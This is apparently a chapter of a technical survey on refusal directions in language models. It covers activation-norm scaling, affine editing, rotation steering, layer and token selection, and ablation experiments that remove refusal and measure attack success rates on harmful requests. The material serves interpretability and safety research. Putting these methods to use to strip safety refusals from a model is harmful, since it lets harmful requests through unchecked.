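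Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, measured the norms (lengths) of activations in Qwen2.5-7B and found that they rose rapidly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose steeply again near the output. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar norms throughout, so the norm alone would not show which prompts the model is about to refuse.

Norms can differ even more between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average norms of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, each at the layer chosen for steering. A model's design also affects how norms grow with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of blocks so far, which keeps the stream's norm roughly constant.

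These lengths matter because each block rescales its input. The equations in the opening section left this step out. In most current models, attention and the MLP read not $x$ but a normalised copy, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) sets out. The usual version, RMSNorm, is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\|x\|/\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $x$ and $g$ is a learned list of gains, one per entry. Doubling $x$ leaves $\mathrm{Norm}(x)$ unchanged. The effect of adding a vector on the next block therefore depends on how long the vector is relative to the activation. A perpendicular push of length 10 turns an activation of length 35 by 16 degrees, but it turns one of length 1,577 by less than half a degree.

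If the norms from *Steering grids* held for the models that Joad and colleagues steered, the strength of 100 in Gemma would be about 13% of the activation norm and the strength of 2.5 in Llama about 7%. The 40-fold gap would shrink to less than twofold. This is only a rough check, since the layers and model versions may differ. (The same calculation for Qwen gives 1%, which suggests that the two Qwen models are not comparable.)

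Equal percentages can still have different effects, because the gains $g$ differ between layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that the overall size and direction of the gains both change systematically with depth in 16 language models.

### Four ways to set the length

Let $n_l$ be the average activation norm at layer $l$. The common conventions for steering are these:

| Convention | Vector added | Length when the multiplier is 1 |
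|---|---|---|
| Unit length | $\alpha\,\hat{r}$ | 1 |
| Raw mean difference | $\alpha\, r$ | Distance between the class averages |
| Fraction of activation norm | $c\, n_l\,\hat{r}$ | Average activation norm at the layer |
| Equal norms | $\alpha\,\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\hat{r}$ | Length of a shared reference vector |

Unit vectors work well for ablation, projections and cosines, which depend only on direction. In steering, however, they leave the coefficient $\alpha$ in the raw activation units of one layer of one model. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large coefficients hurt Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU mainly when applied in early layers, where activations have smaller norms. The problem is worse between models. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, report that one model's constants fail on another, so they recalibrate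 the strength for each model.

With the raw mean difference, $\alpha = 1$ is a natural unit because it moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with a fear vector, gives the clearest case for this scaling. At the three layers it considers, the vectors had norms of 33 to 59 and the activations had norms of about 244 to 391, so the classes were separated by roughly a seventh of the activation norm. Adding a vector as long as the activation itself would have moved it about seven times the distance between the classes, which the paper predicts would produce degenerate text.

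The raw length is unreliable because it depends on the prompts. In the earlier example where requests for tutorials leaked into the harmful set, the vector grew from $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 2)$ and its length from 5 to 5.4, although the refusal part had not changed. Vectors for different behaviours may also differ in length for reasons unrelated to the behaviours. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) criticises the common practice of adding raw vectors with a raw coefficient, because the size of the intervention then varies unpredictably with the vector and the model.

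That paper uses a fraction of the layer's norm instead. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes a step further and uses each token's own norm:

$$x' = x + c\,\|x\|\,\hat{r}$$

It tries values of $c$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Using an average norm instead of each token's own can change the result considerably. In *Steering grids*, the average norm used for Qwen, 1,577, came from prompt tokens, but reply tokens averaged only about 840. Based on the prompt average, adding a vector of length 1,000 should have lengthened activations by about 18%, but it lengthened them by 57%. The first token of a prompt can also distort an average, because many attention heads attend to it by default and its norm is unlike those of other tokens.

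Setting a push as a fraction of the activation norm doesn't account for how far apart the classes are or how much disruption a layer can tolerate. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its pushes this way in a two-billion-parameter model, where the norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. With the same coefficients, the text stayed coherent enough to measure an effect at layer 22, but coherence collapsed at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the larger absolute push. Closeness to the output may matter too, since the relative push was the same and few layers remain to correct the disturbance.

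Equal norms are useful when an experiment compares several vectors. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* steers with refusal, persona and random vectors, and first gives each the length of one reference vector from the same layer:

$$d = \frac{v}{\|v\|}\,\|v_{\text{ref}}\|$$

After normalisation, a persona vector cannot outperform a random one merely by being longer. But the reference length can differ between layers, so the paper's $\alpha = 3$ for the persona vector at layer 20 and $\alpha = 2$ for the refusal vector at layer 14 are not on a common scale. Pushes of the same length can also differ in size relative to the normal range of each behaviour. If the class averages for one behaviour are 5 apart and those for another are 1 apart, a push of 5 covers the normal range of the first behaviour and five times that of the second.

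Scaling vectors to equal norms works best for comparing a direction with control vectors, while scaling by the mean difference works best for trying to reproduce the model's normal refusal state. Readers can convert between the unit, raw and fractional conventions if a paper states $\alpha$, $\|r\|$ and $n_l$, but many papers report only $\alpha$.

### Affine concept editing

The choice of zero point is arbitrary, as is the choice of length. Plain ablation treats a projection of zero as the absence of refusal, although the harmless prompts in the toy example project to 2.2 on average.

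In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose argue that nothing justifies using zero this way. Activations usually lie far from the origin, and the typical level of a behaviour is rarely none at all. They measure an activation from a reference point $x_0$ instead and split the difference into a part along $r$ and a part $p$ at right angles to it:

$$x = x_0 + p + a\,r, \qquad a = \frac{r \cdot (x - x_0)}{\|r\|^2}$$

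The number $a$ says how much of the behaviour the activation contains relative to $x_0$. It is an affine function of $x$, which means a linear function plus a constant. Replacing $a$ with a chosen value $\alpha$ gives

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x_0) + \alpha r$$

This formula still leaves $x_0$ and the length of $r$ open. Marshall and colleagues settle them with two requirements on the average edited activation. At $\alpha = 0$ it should equal the harmless average $\nu$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the harmful average $\mu$. The requirement at $\alpha = 0$ means that $x_0$ must have the same projection as $\nu$, so $\nu$ itself will do. Subtracting the condition at $\alpha = 0$ from the one at $\alpha = 1$ leaves $r = \mu - \nu$. The raw mean-difference length is therefore not optional here: rescaling $r$ to length 1 would break the condition at $\alpha = 1$. The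 resulting method is affine concept editing:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot \nu) + \alpha r$$

In the toy example, the harmful activation $(5, 5, 1)$ has a projection of 7 onto $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, so ablation subtracts $(4.2, 5.6, 0)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 1)$. Restoring the harmless average projection of 2.2 adds $(1.32, 1.76, 0)$ and gives $(2.12, 1.16, 1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the method also adds $r = (3, 4, 0)$, which gives $(5.12, 5.16, 1)$ and raises the projection to the harmful average of 7.2.

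Every prompt ends with the same projection for a given $\alpha$. With activation addition, by contrast, the final projection depends on the initial one. Adding $r$ raises the projection of the harmless activation $(0, 3, 1)$ from 2.4 to 7.4, within the normal harmful range, but it raises that of $(5, 5, 1)$ from 7 to 12, well outside the range. Marshall and colleagues call a method standardised if $\alpha$ determines how much of the behaviour the model shows, regardless of the prompt.

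They tested affine editing on ten models, applying it to every token at one layer near the middle, and found its effects more standardised than those of addition. In Llama 3 8B, however, refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts nearly matched at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, rather than at 0 and 1. A more sophisticated erasure method did not help and often made the results worse. They suggest that either the mean difference misses part of refusal or removing one direction does not fully erase it.

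The most striking result came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Under plain ablation, it replied to a harmful request with a string of digits and word fragments. With the correction and $\alpha = 0$, it answered the same request fluently. After inspecting the activations, Marshall and colleagues concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. A typical projection far from zero would explain that. The paper prints only one pair of replies as evidence, which shows that the correction can matter but not how often it does.

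Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, compared the two kinds of edit in more models. In Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate was about 46% after plain ablation and 78% after affine editing. In Qwen2.5-72B the order reversed, with about 89% for plain ablation and 57% for affine editing. They take this as a sign that some models represent refusal linearly and others affinely. But the comparison cannot establish which geometry a model uses, because they applied plain ablation at every layer and the affine edit at only one, so the differences could come from the number of layers edited as well as the choice of origin.

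### Rotations that keep the length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction of an activation and its length. A rotation changes only the direction. Most rotation methods pick a plane, spanned by the refusal direction $b_1$ and a perpendicular unit vector $b_2$, and turn the part of the activation that lies in it:

$$x' = x - \left(b_1b_1^\top + b_2b_2^\top\right)x + \begin{bmatrix} b_1 & b_2\end{bmatrix} R_\theta \begin{bmatrix} b_1 & b_2\end{bmatrix}^\top x$$

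Here $R_\theta$ is the two-dimensional rotation by an angle $\theta$. It leaves the part of $x$ outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside. Since the two parts are perpendicular, the length of $x$ also stays the same, by the Pythagorean theorem.

In the toy example, let $b_1 = \hat{r}$ and $b_2 = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The activation $(5, 5, 1)$ has a component of 7 along $b_1$ and −1 along $b_2$. Rotating until the refusal component is zero gives about $(5.66, -4.24, 1)$, whose length is still 7.14, whereas ablation shrinks the activation to 1.41. But the component along $b_2$ is now −7.07. The length taken from one direction has to go into another, so a rotation can amplify something unrelated. (The toy exaggerates this effect, because in real models the refusal direction usually accounts for a small share of the activation.)

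*Selective Steering* uses this formula. Dang and Ngo claim that an earlier method, Angular Steering, fails to keep activation lengths constant in practice. However, the formula they print for Angular Steering does keep them constant, because it replaces the part of each activation in the plane with another vector of equal length in the same plane. The methods differ in that Angular Steering rotates every activation to the same angle within the plane, while *Selective Steering* rotates every activation by the same amount. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate was 74% with *Selective Steering* and 13% with standard Angular Steering. *Selective Steering* also edits only selected layers, so this gap is not evidence that preserving length helps.

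A cleaner test comes from Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They set the angle and the length separately:

$$x' = \beta\,\|x\|\left(\gamma\,\hat{r} + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\hat{p}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the cosine that the edited activation should have with $\hat{r}$, $\beta$ multiplies its length, and $\hat{p}$ is a unit vector along the part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. With $\beta = 1$ this is a pure rotation. They ran it on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and on datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

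Their results support only part of the case for rotation. Linear classifiers recognised the concepts about as well from activations scaled to length 1 as from raw ones, and did little better than chance when given only the length, so direction carries the concept. But strictly preserving length damaged fluency under strong steering. At $\gamma = 0.7$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

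Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. At a cosine of 0.7, the component perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ is only 71% of the activation's original length, and scaling the activation by $\beta = 1.2$ raises that to 86%. The next block normalises its input, so that input is the same for any $\beta$. The scaling more likely matters through later layers, because adding their outputs to the stream changes a longer activation proportionally less. None of these experiments involved refusal, and all steered at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model.

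Preserving an activation's length also doesn't keep it near its starting point. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) learned rotations in a subspace larger than a single plane, and the rotated activations ended up nearly at right angles to the originals.

Comparing rotation with addition requires a common scale, because rotation is set by an angle and addition by a coefficient. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) matches rotation methods by angle but leaves activation addition on its own scale from −10 to 10. Aparin and Gaintseva make a fairer comparison by searching for the coefficient that gives addition the same average cosine as the rotation. They also found that adding a vector and then restoring the original length gave much the same results as adding it alone, as one would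 expect if blocks respond mostly to direction.

### What happens as steering gets stronger

Most researchers choose $\alpha$ by trial and error. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer the first theoretical account of how $\alpha$ affects steering. They analyse a simplified model that stores one freely trained vector for each context and converts it into token probabilities with a single matrix. They define a concept as a set of tokens and use a mean difference as the steering vector.

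In this model, the total probability of the target concept rises with $\alpha$ along an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then fall, because strong steering concentrates probability on the few tokens most closely tied to the concept. Tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens within it, so over a range of strengths the concept dominates but the wording still varies.

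Steering also makes the model worse at predicting its training text. For small $\alpha$, the increase in cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is approximately

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$. $M$ assigns each token the average log of its probability after contexts that show the concept, minus the same average for contexts that do not. The variance is over the tokens that could follow context $j$. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because a fully trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter.

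The simplified model has no normalisation, which real transformers apply once more before they compute token scores. At very large strengths the added vector swamps the original activation:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x + \alpha r) \to \mathrm{Norm}(r) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

Later blocks also read normalised inputs, so their contributions stay bounded. The output then depends only on $r$ and no longer on the prompt, and the loss levels off.

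Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. The loss was U-shaped around $\alpha = 0$ in every model. Concept probability was mostly S-shaped, but in some cases the text degenerated into mostly punctuation. They recommend first finding the strength at which output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the most effective value that keeps the loss within a set limit.

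Refusal was not among the twelve concepts, but the rise and fall of single-token probabilities matters for measuring it. A score based only on the probability of "I" as the first token could drop at high strengths while the model still refuses with different wording.

Siu and colleagues used affine editing to add the refusal vector at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 to models with weak safety training or with refusal already removed. A strength of 1 generally made the models safer, but larger strengths gave inconsistent results. In an edited Gemma-2-9B, strengths of 2 and 3 led to more harmful answers than no steering. The theory predicts that the target concept rises steadily with strength, so at least one of its assumptions fails here. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal in such models may be neither linear nor affine, or that the mean difference may be a poor estimate of its direction.

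### Cosine, projection and centring

The same choices of length and origin also matter when researchers measure activations along a direction without intervening. Projections are comparable only among activations of similar norm, which usually means within one layer. Even within a layer, norms can vary between prompts, and Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen layers. Cosine similarity avoids this problem and is closer to the normalised activation that the next block uses.

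Cosine can also mislead when all activations at a layer point roughly the same way. Suppose we add 48 to the third number of every activation in the toy example. The harmful activation $(5, 5, 1)$ becomes $(5, 5, 49)$ and the harmless $(0, 3, 1)$ becomes $(0, 3, 49)$. Nothing relevant to refusal has changed, and the mean difference is still $(3, 4, 0)$. But the cosine between the two activations rises from 0.71 to 0.99, and their cosines with $\hat{r}$ fall to 0.14 and 0.05, so both look almost unrelated to refusal.

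Centring fixes this by subtracting the average activation, here $(2.5, 4, 50)$, before computing cosines. The two activations become $(2.5, 1, -1)$ and $(-2.5, -1, -1)$. Their cosines with $\hat{r}$ are now 0.80 and −0.80, and the cosine between them is −0.76.

| Reading in the shifted toy example | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful activation, cosine with $\hat{r}$ | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Harmless activation, cosine with $\hat{r}$ | 0.05 | −0.80 |
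| Harmful activation, projection | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Harmless activation, projection | 2.4 | −2.3 |

The gap between the projections is 4.6 with or without centring, since centring shifts all of them equally. Centring therefore doesn't improve a detector that compares projections with a fitted threshold, but it can change the result of a rule based on signs. Dang and Ngo steer only at layers where the harmful and harmless averages project with opposite signs. The toy averages project to 7.2 and 2.2, so their rule would skip this layer. After centring, the averages project to 2.5 and −2.5, and the layer would qualify.

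Researchers have to choose which average to use as the centre. The average over the whole dataset shifts if more of the prompts are harmful, and the harmless average used in affine editing depends on which requests count as ordinary. Cosine similarities computed after centring are comparable across papers only if the papers used similar reference prompts.

*COSMIC* shows why this matters in practice. Siu and colleagues use cosines between activations to select a refusal direction, and argue that the measure does not depend on where the origin is. The toy example shows that it does. When they compared harmful with harmless prompts layer by layer, the cosine was abnormally high in Gemma-2-27B, and they suggest that this could make a good refusal direction very hard to extract. Plain ablation did fail there, with an attack success rate of 0%. (The paper's table gives 53% for affine editing,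 but its text says that affine editing could not remove refusal in this model.)

However, a high raw cosine has at least two possible causes. The model may barely distinguish the two kinds of prompt at that layer, or a large component common to all prompts may hide a clear difference. To tell which is the case, one could centre the activations and compare the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class. Of the two causes, only a weak distinction would make the direction hard to estimate, because a shared component cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other.

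## Choosing the layer and token position

The mean-difference method yields 160 candidate vectors for Llama-3 8B, but most experiments use only one. Some candidates control refusal and others do nothing, so the rule for choosing one affects what an experiment can establish.

### Scoring refusal from one token

Arditi and colleagues rank the candidates with the same first-token estimate of refusal that they use to filter prompts. Each model family opens most of its refusals in one or two ways, so they list those opening tokens: "I" for Gemma and Llama (as in "I cannot"), and "I" or "As" for Qwen (as in "I'm sorry" and "As an AI"). The summed probability of the listed tokens is $P_{\text{refusal}}$, and the refusal metric is its log-odds:

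$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The log-odds metric is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ at 0.9. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. This spread helps researchers rank candidates when many of them remove refusal almost completely.

### The selection rule

Arditi and colleagues compute three scores for each candidate, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts:

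- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts under ablation of the candidate. Lower means that ablation removes more refusal.
- The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts after adding the candidate at its own layer.
- The KL score measures side effects. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the first-token probabilities with and without ablation, on harmless prompts.

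They pick the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those from the first 80% of layers that have an induce score above 0 and a KL score below 0.1.

The layer limit excludes late layers because their activations lie close to the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to score the next token. Ablating a candidate direction from a late layer could simply stop the model from writing "I". That would give an excellent bypass score, since the metric is the probability of "I", but would reveal little about refusal.

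| Model | Token position | Layer | Depth | Bypass | Induce | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | last | 15 of 24 | 63% | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 72B | last | 62 of 80 | 78% | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2B | 2nd from last | 10 of 18 | 56% | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| Llama-2 13B | last | 26 of 40 | 65% | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | last | 21 of 80 | 26% | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
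| Llama-3 8B | 5th from last | 12 of 32 | 38% | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 5th from last | 25 of 80 | 31% | −7.8 | 0.126 | 0.021 |

The rule selects the direction whose removal most reduces refusal, and requires only a minimum score for inducing refusal when the direction is added. Llama-3 70B barely meets that minimum. Its induce score of 0.126 corresponds to a probability of about 53% that the reply opens like a refusal, compared with over 99.9% for Llama-3 8B. The score was measured on only 32 prompts, so a different sample could have put it below the minimum. For this model, the selection scores are much stronger evidence that removing the direction stops refusal than that adding it causes refusal.

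Some selected vectors are also close to the limits. The vector for Qwen 72B comes from layer 62, where the cut-off is 64, and the one for Llama-2 13B has a KL score of 0.092. A slightly different threshold might have produced a different vector.

Later papers changed parts of the rule. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) considers only the last token position. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes the bypass score by subtracting the vector once instead of ablating it, so the vector's length matters as well as its direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) searches every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth. For methods that need a steering strength, it also searches integer values from −3 to 3.

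*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes both scores as refusal rates but still requires an induce score above 0. Taken literally, this requirement excludes very little, because a single refusal puts the rate above 0. The same threshold is stricter for log-odds, where a score above 0 means that a refusal opening is more likely than not.

### What the chosen layer implies

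Arditi and colleagues take the refusal vector for Llama-3 8B from layer 12. They ablate it at every layer but add it only at layer 12. When addition works, it shows that the vector affects the layers after 12. Neither intervention establishes that the model decides to refuse at layer 12.

The choice of layer may also affect what the vector represents. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that models recognise a harmful request and carry out the refusal in different layers. If so, an early direction and a late one could both control refusal but represent different things.

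Methods that choose a layer by how well it predicts refusal seem to favour later layers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) correlates projections with a refusal confidence score in Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. The correlation peaks at 0.835 in layer 42 of 48, and the paper concludes that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) recommends layer 13 of 16 for Llama-3.2-1B, based on how well each layer separates 40 harmful from 40 benign prompts. The 80% limit would exclude both layers.

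A late layer can predict refusal well just because earlier layers have already determined that the model will refuse, and the late layer is producing the wording. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests its choice of layer by intervening. Subtracting the direction at layer 13 removed refusal in full replies, whereas subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Across layers, separability and steering effect had a correlation of 0.945, but both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Ranking the same model's layers by the effect of ablation puts layer 9 first.

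The best token position varies too. In nine of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the position chosen by the selection rule was the last token before the reply. In both Llama-3 models it was the marker that closes the user's turn. Yi 6B and Qwen use the same chat template, but the chosen position was the closing marker in Yi 6B and the final line break in Qwen, so the template does not explain the difference.

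### Whether one direction serves every layer

Ablating one vector everywhere makes sense only if other layers represent refusal along roughly the same direction. There is some reason to expect this, because the mean difference at a fixed token position accumulates from layer to layer just as the residual stream does:

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + d^{(l)}$$

Here $d^{(l)}$ is the average output of layer $l$ on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. Suppose the mean difference is $(3, 4, 0)$ at one layer, as in the toy example, and the next few layers add $(0, 0, 5)$. The new mean difference is $(3, 4, 5)$. Its cosine with the old one is only 0.71, even though it still contains all of the old difference. So a direction can persist across layers even when the cosine between their mean differences is moderate.

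A cosine near zero is harder to explain by later layers only adding perpendicular vectors. The sum of those vectors would have to be about ten times as long as the original difference to bring the cosine down to 0.1. More likely, later layers also cancel part of what earlier layers wrote.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured such drift for directions that control risk-taking, not refusal. In all four models it tested, the absolute cosine between versions of a direction two layers apart was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to chance, though one direction, based on a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drift, because the small-sample estimates of Joad and colleagues closely matched their reference at a fixed layer.

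Drift also affects how researchers should compare two concepts across layers. The risk-taking paper computes the cosine between the two concepts' vectors at each layer, then averages the cosines. Averaging each concept's vectors over the layers first would mix nearly perpendicular vectors and hide the relationship between the concepts.

How much the refusal direction changes between layers seems to depend on the model. In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the directions vary considerably across early layers but stay similar from about layer 14 onwards. Llama-3.1-8B's directions are also closely aligned from the middle layers on. In Llama-3.2-1B, each layer's direction resembles only those of nearby layers, and the similarity fades with distance. Ablating the best single direction was also much less effective in this model, which is consistent with no single direction working across the whole network. These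 comparisons come from informal replications with small models and an AI judge, so the difference between models is only suggestive.

Giving each layer its own direction does not necessarily help. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating layer 12's direction everywhere and ablating each layer's own direction both led to an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful prompts. The refusal metric, which is based only on the first token, fell to −3.7 with the single direction but only to −1.0 with separate ones. These values correspond to probabilities of about 2% and 27% that the reply opens with a refusal. The metric can therefore score two interventions differently even when a judge that evaluates the whole reply scores them the same.

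Leaving layer 12 out of the layer-by-layer version gave 98%. Layer 12 could still be important, because layer 13 probably removes nearly the same component.

Some researchers choose a direction for its similarity to the others. Dang and Ngo compute the mean difference at each of $L$ layers and keep the one with the highest average cosine with the rest:

$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{d^{(k)}} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\cos\big(d^{(k)}, d^{(j)}\big)$$

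This method needs no test of behaviour, and it makes sense if most layers share a direction. If the direction changes gradually from layer to layer, the method will tend to pick a middle layer just because it has close neighbours on both sides. Even a shared direction separates harmful from harmless prompts better at some layers than at others. In Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of prompt projected close to zero onto the chosen direction in early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers, and moved somewhat closer together near the output.

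### When the first token is uninformative

The refusal metric works only if a model opens its refusals in a predictable way. Siu and colleagues point out that it would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss a refusal that starts with "Here's why I cannot help". It also fails if a model refuses everything, since harmful and harmless prompts then get the same opening.

Reasoning models are a more common problem, because their output starts with a chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain, then scored each reply for compliance from 0 to 1. Holding the chain fixed cut the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.21 to 0.11 in a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that the models don't settle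 on refusing before they begin to reason.

In the distilled model, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether the model complied. For one prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning opened with the model "trying to figure out" the task, and 0.00 when it opened by describing someone asking for help.

Yamaguchi and colleagues sort prompts by whether the model's sampled replies consistently refuse or comply. They average activations over either the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought, then take the difference in means between the two groups. This method takes far more computation than reading one token's probabilities.

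### COSMIC

COSMIC, the selection method that Siu and colleagues introduced, scores candidates by their effect on internal activations instead of on the first token. It works as follows:

1. Compute mean differences at every layer for the last five token positions, using 180 training prompts per class.
2. Find the 10% of layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity. These are the layers at which to measure effects, and the chosen direction can come from elsewhere.
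3. For each candidate, run 100 harmless validation prompts with the vector added and 100 harmful ones with it ablated. Record the average activations at the measuring layers.
4. Choose the candidate that makes each class look most like the other.

If $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average harmless and harmful activations, $\bar{a}_+$ is the harmless average after addition, and $\bar{b}_-$ is the harmful average after ablation, the score is

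$$\cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}_-)$$

COSMIC keeps the 80% layer limit and the KL limit of 0.1. The KL filter uses output probabilities, although Siu and colleagues describe the method as entirely independent of model outputs. COSMIC does avoid using a list of refusal tokens.

Siu and colleagues' method also needs a filter for the last token position. In Llama-3.1-70B, scores for the other four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the last position's scores rose sharply in later layers. Siu and colleagues attribute this rise to the last token's closeness to the reply, which lets an intervention change late activations without affecting refusal. They therefore discard last-token candidates from layers beyond the median peak layer of the other positions.

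COSMIC was tested on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For plain ablation, the original rule also found a direction in seven of them. The two methods' chosen layers never differed by more than one, although the token positions matched in only four models. The close agreement on layers is good evidence that the layer choice is not an artefact of looking for "I" at the start of a reply. COSMIC's directions were usually about as effective as the original rule's and sometimes less so.

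The eighth model was Gemma-2-27B, where no candidate passed the original rule and COSMIC chose the fourth-last token at layer 0. Plain ablation failed completely in this model, and adding the vector caused almost no refusals. Both failures probably come from the chosen layer and token, not from how Gemma represents refusal. At the input to layer 0, an activation is only the embedding of its token, and the template tokens are the same in every prompt, so the mean difference there should be zero apart from rounding error.

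Siu and colleagues also made six models refuse everything by adding an instruction to the prompts. When only the validation prompts contained it, COSMIC chose the same layer and position as before in 10 of 12 cases (six models with two editing methods each). When the training prompts contained it too, results became erratic. In Qwen2.5-72B, the attack success rate under plain ablation fell from nearly 90% to 17%, while in Llama-3.1-8B it rose from about 62% to 84%. COSMIC can evidently select a good direction when the outputs are uninformative, but only if there are good candidates.

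### Selecting on the behaviour that one reports

Choosing the best of many candidates makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 30 layers all have a true attack success rate of 80%. With 32 test prompts, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the highest of 30 independent estimates will be about two standard errors, or 14 points, too high. With 512 prompts, the excess is under 4 points. Estimates from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real bias should be smaller.

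Testing on new prompts removes this bias, and Arditi and colleagues keep a separate set for that purpose. They also choose the vector using the first-token metric but report scores based on full replies, which would reveal a vector that merely suppressed the word "I". The scores in the table above come from the selection prompts, so they are probably slightly too high.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) selected layer 52 on two development sets, confirmed the choice on a third, and fixed the direction before the main analysis. None of the 13 cases in that analysis were among the prompts used to compute the direction.

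In the later paper *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) separate layer selection from evaluation less clearly. They state that they chose each model's layer by its attack success rate on the full test set, but also that all reported results come from a held-out test set. If both statements refer to the same 512 prompts, the peak rates are somewhat too high. The paper's main claim is that ablating the direction in a minority of the model's components preserves most of that peak effect. An inflated peak would make the preserved share look smaller, so the bias probably makes the evidence for this claim look weaker than it is.

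The vector is still the best of many candidates, even when it is tested on held-out prompts. A successful test supports the claim that some mean-difference vector controls refusal in the model, but not that a typical layer's vector would. A strict comparison with random directions would select them the same way, by searching 160 random vectors and testing the best one on new prompts.

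## Testing whether the direction controls refusal

Once they had chosen a vector for each model, Arditi and colleagues tested whether it controls refusal in whole replies to new prompts.

### The 13-model experiment

The 13 models have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and come from five families: Qwen (four models), Yi (two), Gemma (two), Llama 2 (three) and Llama 3 (two). The Gemma and Llama developers trained refusal with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between replies. The Qwen and Yi developers used ordinary fine-tuning.

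To test removal, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories such as malware, fraud and disinformation. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position while the model wrote up to 512 tokens. They then gave the replies a refusal score, based on 12 stock phrases, and a safety score. To test addition, they gave each model 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added the vector at every token position, at the layer it came from.

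Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablation lowered both scores. The paper shows most results only as bars but gives exact values for Llama-3 8B:

| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on its own harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
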